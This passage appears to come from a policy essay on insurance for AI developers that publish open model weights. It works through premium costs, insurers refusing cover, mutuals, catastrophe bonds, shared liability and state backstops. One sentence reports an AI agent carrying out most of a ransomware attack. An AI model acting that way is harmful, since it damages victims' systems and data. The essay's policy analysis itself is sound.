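| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Open to companies that develop their own models, but a stranger's attack is not on the list |

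None of these products is designed for publishers of weights. Even OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is a disputed figure, according to Semafor.

Many insurers still cover injuries and physical damage caused by a defective AI product, so a publisher's general liability policy might pay for them. But in February 2026 a Delaware judge held that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of claims that its social media services were negligently designed to be addictive. The ruling makes cover for publishers less certain, because people harmed by a published model might also allege negligent design.

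The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about everyday claims, insurers may be slow to cover publishers of dangerous models, who are among the hardest customers to assess.

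### What $300 million of cover would cost

Trout compares the ceiling of about $20 billion for one company's cover with the whole industry's resources. American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, which is the money they have beyond what they expect to pay out. Trout roughly estimates that this surplus supports $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover for drivers, homeowners and businesses. A $20 billion claim from one customer would therefore use up nearly 2% of the industry's surplus.

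For catastrophic AI risks, Trout's ceiling is nearer $500 million. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it also warned investors that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

At Trout's rates of 6% to 10% of the limit, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The table compares that cost with the mid-2025 revenues Trout gives for three startups and with an invented non-profit.

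| Developer | Yearly income | Premium as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | About $100 million | 18% to 30% |
| Mistral | About $30 million | 60% to 100% |
| Imbue | Under $10 million | More than 180% to 300% |
| Invented non-profit | $5 million | 360% to 600% |

The startups' revenues have probably changed a great deal since then, and a startup can pay a premium with its investors' money. A non-profit can't raise money by selling shares. If the one in the table spent a tenth of its income on insurance, it could buy only $5 million to $8 million of cover.

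The cover would also have to last for years after the release. Ten years at the same rates would cost $180 million to $300 million. At the top rate, the premiums would equal the full limit, so a developer that could raise $300 million might prefer to deposit it and get it back if there were no claims.

### When a refusal becomes a ban

A lack of insurance can stop an activity even when no law prohibits it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut Iran's oil exports sharply by denying tankers liability insurance, which nearly all major oil ports require. CSIS uses this example to argue that, for most businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited.

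If no insurer offered cover, a mandate on publishers would turn commercial pressure on the developer into a legal ban on publishing, even if the insurers' reasons had little to do with the model. For example, they might already have as much AI risk as they wanted. A developer can usually challenge a regulator's refusal in court, but it normally cannot force a private insurer to sell it a policy. If the mandate applied only to published weights, the developer could still host the model, though a university might lack the computers to serve many users.

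Weil argues that if a company has to slow down or change direction because it cannot afford the premium, the system is working as it should. This is persuasive when the premium roughly matches the expected harm and the developer receives most of the benefit. If a release has an expected harm of $24 million and is worth $10 million to its developer and nothing to anyone else, a $24 million premium should stop it.

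The argument is weaker when insurers refuse to quote any price. An insurer could lose $300 million by covering a dangerous model, but by turning away a harmless one it loses only the profit on a premium of perhaps $24 million. The insurer also earns nothing from the research or competition that the harmless model's release would have made possible. An insurer that cannot tell the two apart is therefore financially safer refusing both.

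Insurers often lack the information to tell whether a model is dangerous. According to CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers about AI rested on opinion rather than data. A refusal may therefore mean that the model is dangerous, or only that the insurer doesn't know how to assess it. Lawmakers could require insurers to give written reasons for refusing, so that the developer would at least know whether better tests might change the decision.

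### The case that closed developers already have an advantage

Supporters of open models object that a mandate would add to an existing disadvantage. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that closed developers can cope with vague liability rules because they can monitor use of their models and suspend accounts. Open developers may face claims over modifications they never saw. Exempting cheap or small models does not solve the problem, because a developer that crosses the threshold suddenly faces liability it cannot estimate.

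Ramakrishnan and others, by contrast, think the difficulty of tracing harm to a downloaded model lowers its publisher's legal risk. Both views could be right, because a publisher may expect to pay less in damages on average than a closed developer while being less sure what it will owe. Insurers charge extra for that uncertainty, so under a mandate, a publisher with only a vague worry about lawsuits would have to pay a premium that reflects it before release.

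The AI Frontiers essay also lists benefits that an insurer has no reason to count. Outsiders can look for hidden faults in an open model, specialists can adapt it to their own work, and businesses can run it without sending their data to the developer. By August 2025, people had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models. The essay warns that if frontier models stay closed, everyone else will have to rent essential tools from a few large firms.

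The essay's claim that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage is now harder to defend. In July 2026, according to CSIS, the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware attack in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did the rest. But the essay's argument about unequal legal risk doesn't depend on how dangerous the models are. The essay would also accept some duties before release, including outside evaluations and a written release decision that takes account of foreseeable risks. Those duties would cost much less than insurance but provide no money for victims.

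### Exemptions, subsidies and grace periods

Exempting non-profits would keep them publishing, but it has the same weaknesses as a threshold based on developer size.

If a rule for AI required only the cover that the market offers at a reasonable price, as American launch law does, developers that could not find such cover would be exempt, and a refusal by insurers would no longer act as a ban. But insurers would be most likely to refuse the models they considered most dangerous, so the exemption would often apply to the releases with the strongest case for cover. It would be safer to let a public body grant exemptions individually, after testing the model and weighing its benefits.

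A subsidy keeps the cover in place, and its form affects how careful the developer is. Suppose a university faces a premium of $24 million, which better safeguards would reduce to $18 million. If the state pays half of whatever the insurer charges, the safeguards save the university $3 million. If the state instead gives it a fixed $12 million, which costs the state the same at the original premium, the safeguards save the university the full $6 million, so it has a stronger incentive to add them.

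Trout suggests that the amount of cover could depend on a small developer's level of activity, to make it affordable. That suits a company with few customers for its hosted model, but not a publisher of weights, because other people do most of the activity involving its model.

A grace period would give insurers time to develop policies before the mandate began. For most activities, a business that starts uninsured can buy cover when the deadline arrives, but an open-weight model published during the grace period would stay in circulation, and its publisher might have closed by the deadline. Developers would also have a reason to release their most dangerous models before then. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to offer such models only as a hosted service until cover became available, but if no insurer ever offered it, the requirement would amount to a ban on releasing the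 weights.

### Six ways to enlarge the supply

If private insurers will not sell enough cover, somebody else has to bear the risk. Developers of closed models are obvious candidates because some of them have a lot of money. Anthropic, which doesn't publish its weights, had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is doubtful that such a company would agree to pay for a disaster caused by a competitor's free model.

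| Arrangement | Who pays for a disaster | What rewards care before release | What an open release could cost closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | Its members | A lower premium and inspection by the mutual | A share of the loss |
| Compulsory pool of insurers | Insurers, and perhaps their other customers | A lower premium, if the pool may charge by risk | Little, unless they pay a levy |
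| Catastrophe bond | Investors | A lower yearly payment | Higher payments on their own bonds afterwards |
| Shared residual liability | The publisher, then other developers | Pressure from other developers | Most of the loss |
| State backstop | Insurers, then the state | The insurers' share of the loss | A surcharge, if it falls on developers |
| Risk-priced state indemnity | The state | A lower fee | Nothing, if each developer pays for its own risk |

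### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Trout would encourage frontier developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did. A mutual returns surplus premiums to its members, so it should be cheaper than an ordinary insurer. Its members would all benefit from safety research and could contribute engineers who understand the models. If the developers failed to agree on a mutual, Trout would have the government force insurers to cover them through a pool called a joint underwriting association.

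Suppose four closed developers and one publisher of weights form a mutual and share large losses equally. If the published model causes $2 billion of damage, each member pays $400 million, so the closed developers pay $1.6 billion in total. They would probably demand a much higher premium from the publisher and a right to examine its model before release. They might also vote to exclude the publisher. If the mutual were the only approved insurer, the closed developers could then decide whether a competitor could publish.

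A law could require the mutual to accept every developer at a price approved by an independent actuary. It could also put open releases in a separate account that only their publishers paid into. Closed developers would then have little to object to, but an account with two or three members could not absorb a large loss. Large developers do have some reason to share the risk, because OpenAI publishes some weights itself and, as Trout notes, one serious accident could damage the whole industry's reputation.

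In a compulsory pool, each insurer might have to take a share of the risk in proportion to its other business. A hundred insurers taking an average of $5 million each could provide $500 million of cover, and no single claim would threaten any of them. Trout expects higher premiums than in a mutual, and probably less spending on prevention. Closed developers would have less reason to object, because insurers would bear the loss.

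If the pool had to accept every applicant, insurers could no longer stop a release, harmless or dangerous, by refusing cover, so the premium would have to discourage the dangerous ones. If politicians kept the premium low to help open developers, the pool would lose money and insurers would try to recover it from their other customers.

### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors every year. If a defined catastrophe happened, the money would go towards compensation and the investors would lose some or all of it.

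The proposal assumes that investors can expect to lose 2% of their money a year and will want an extra return of four to six times that. To cover both, the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. If five laboratories each paid $10 million, the combined $50 million could support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. The proposal suggests the market could later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

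A bond for $300 million would cost $30 million to $42 million a year, more than the insurance Trout describes. But the money is already set aside, so victims could be paid even if the insurer or developer failed. To protect victims of an open release, the law would have to make the developer fund the yearly payments in advance. Five years of payments at 12% of the bond's value would cost $180 million.

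Each developer's payments would also depend on an independent rating of its safety practices. For an open release, lawmakers would have to base the payments mainly on the developer's rating on the day of publication.

The event that triggers payment also matters more for open weights. If that event is a court judgment against the publisher, victims of an untraceable copy get nothing. Under an alternative in the proposal, the bond pays when total AI-related losses across the industry pass a set level. Victims would not have to identify the model, but someone would still have to establish that AI was involved. This trigger gives each developer less reason to be careful, because its own conduct has little effect on whether the bond pays.

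Closed developers could accept bonds more easily than a mutual, because investors would bear the loss. But under the industry-wide version, a disaster with a published model could cost investors the money behind every developer's bonds, and investors would then charge every developer more for new bonds. Bonds can also fail to sell, which the AI Frontiers proposal treats as useful evidence that the risk is higher than people thought. Under a mandate, unsold bonds would also stop the model's release, even though investors might have stayed away only because an AI disaster would also hurt their technology shares.

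### Making other developers pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make the rest of the industry pay what the responsible company cannot. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, perhaps measured by its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Weil supports a similar arrangement for losses too large to insure, modelled on the payments that American reactor owners make after an accident.

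Suppose the non-profit with $5 million has $300 million of insurance and publishes a model that causes $2 billion of damage. The insurer and the non-profit together pay $305 million, leaving $1.695 billion unpaid. Three other developers with equal risk scores would each pay $565 million.

Friedman's main protection against carelessness is that other developers pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. This works well for a company with $50 billion to lose, but it wouldn't make a non-profit with $5 million more careful, because most of any large loss it caused would already fall on other people, which is the problem Shavell describes. Any extra care would have to come from pressure by the developers who might have to cover the rest. Friedman expects them to share safety tools and agree on common standards and audits.

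A non-profit that wanted those tools might cooperate, but other developers could not stop it from publishing unless the law or a contract let them. Friedman proposes an explicit antitrust exemption for safety agreements. If that exemption covered decisions about open releases, closed developers could use it to block a free competitor and call the decision a safety measure. They would have both safety and commercial motives, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had driven the decision. An independent tester could examine the model instead, and closed developers could submit evidence but not vote.

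Closed developers are likely to resist this arrangement more than any other. A formula based on revenue and computing power would make them pay the most for a release they had not chosen, and they could monitor its publisher only until the weights were out. They would object even more to paying for a foreign laboratory that contributed nothing.

### The state as the last payer

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States began sharing the cost of terrorism insurance. Insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay the first part of any loss (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). The government pays most of the rest after a very large attack, then recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on business insurance.

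As an invented example, suppose an AI disaster costs $3 billion. Insurers pay the first $500 million and the government pays 80% of the rest, so the government pays $2 billion and insurers pay $1 billion in total. Insurers could offer more cover because the state would take most of a very large loss, and they would still have a reason to inspect the model. Closed developers might welcome this if every business paid the surcharge, as happens with terrorism, but shops and factories would then be paying for an AI company's mistake. If only AI developers paid it, the closed ones would again be paying for an open release.

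A coalition of insurers and AI researchers has suggested a design closer to the nuclear one. CSIS reports that about $500 million of private cover would pay first, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, and then the government. The coalition criticises the terrorism programme as a subsidy that has encouraged carelessness. Its own design would keep more of the industry's money at risk than that programme does, but the industry would again have to decide how to share the cost of the fund, because a publisher with little money would contribute little and might cause the largest claim.

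The terrorism programme could help with insurers' lack of knowledge as well as their lack of capacity. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combined a plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues recommend a similar exercise for AI and put the cost of the terrorism programme at only $4 million to $7 million a year. In one scenario, attackers could use a modified open-weight model against hundreds of hospitals. Insurers would learn how many of their customers might claim at once, but not how likely such an attack was.

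Trout has also proposed that the government insure developers against disasters too large for the market, and charge each one according to its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the danger, and a scoring method would reward honest answers. If the experts put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01%, the fee would be $100 million a year. The government would spend the money on safety research, adding to what developers chose to contribute to each project. For a disaster that left nobody to compensate, the fee would act only as a tax on the risk.

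This arrangement would burden closed developers least, since each pays for its own risk and taxpayers cover any shortfall. For an open model, the government would have to collect the fee before release for the whole period in which the model could be dangerous, and that sum would be far beyond a non-profit's means. Closed developers would also help to estimate the danger of a competitor's model, and a high estimate could keep that model off the market. The scoring method is meant to reward honest estimates, but a company might earn more by keeping a free rival out.
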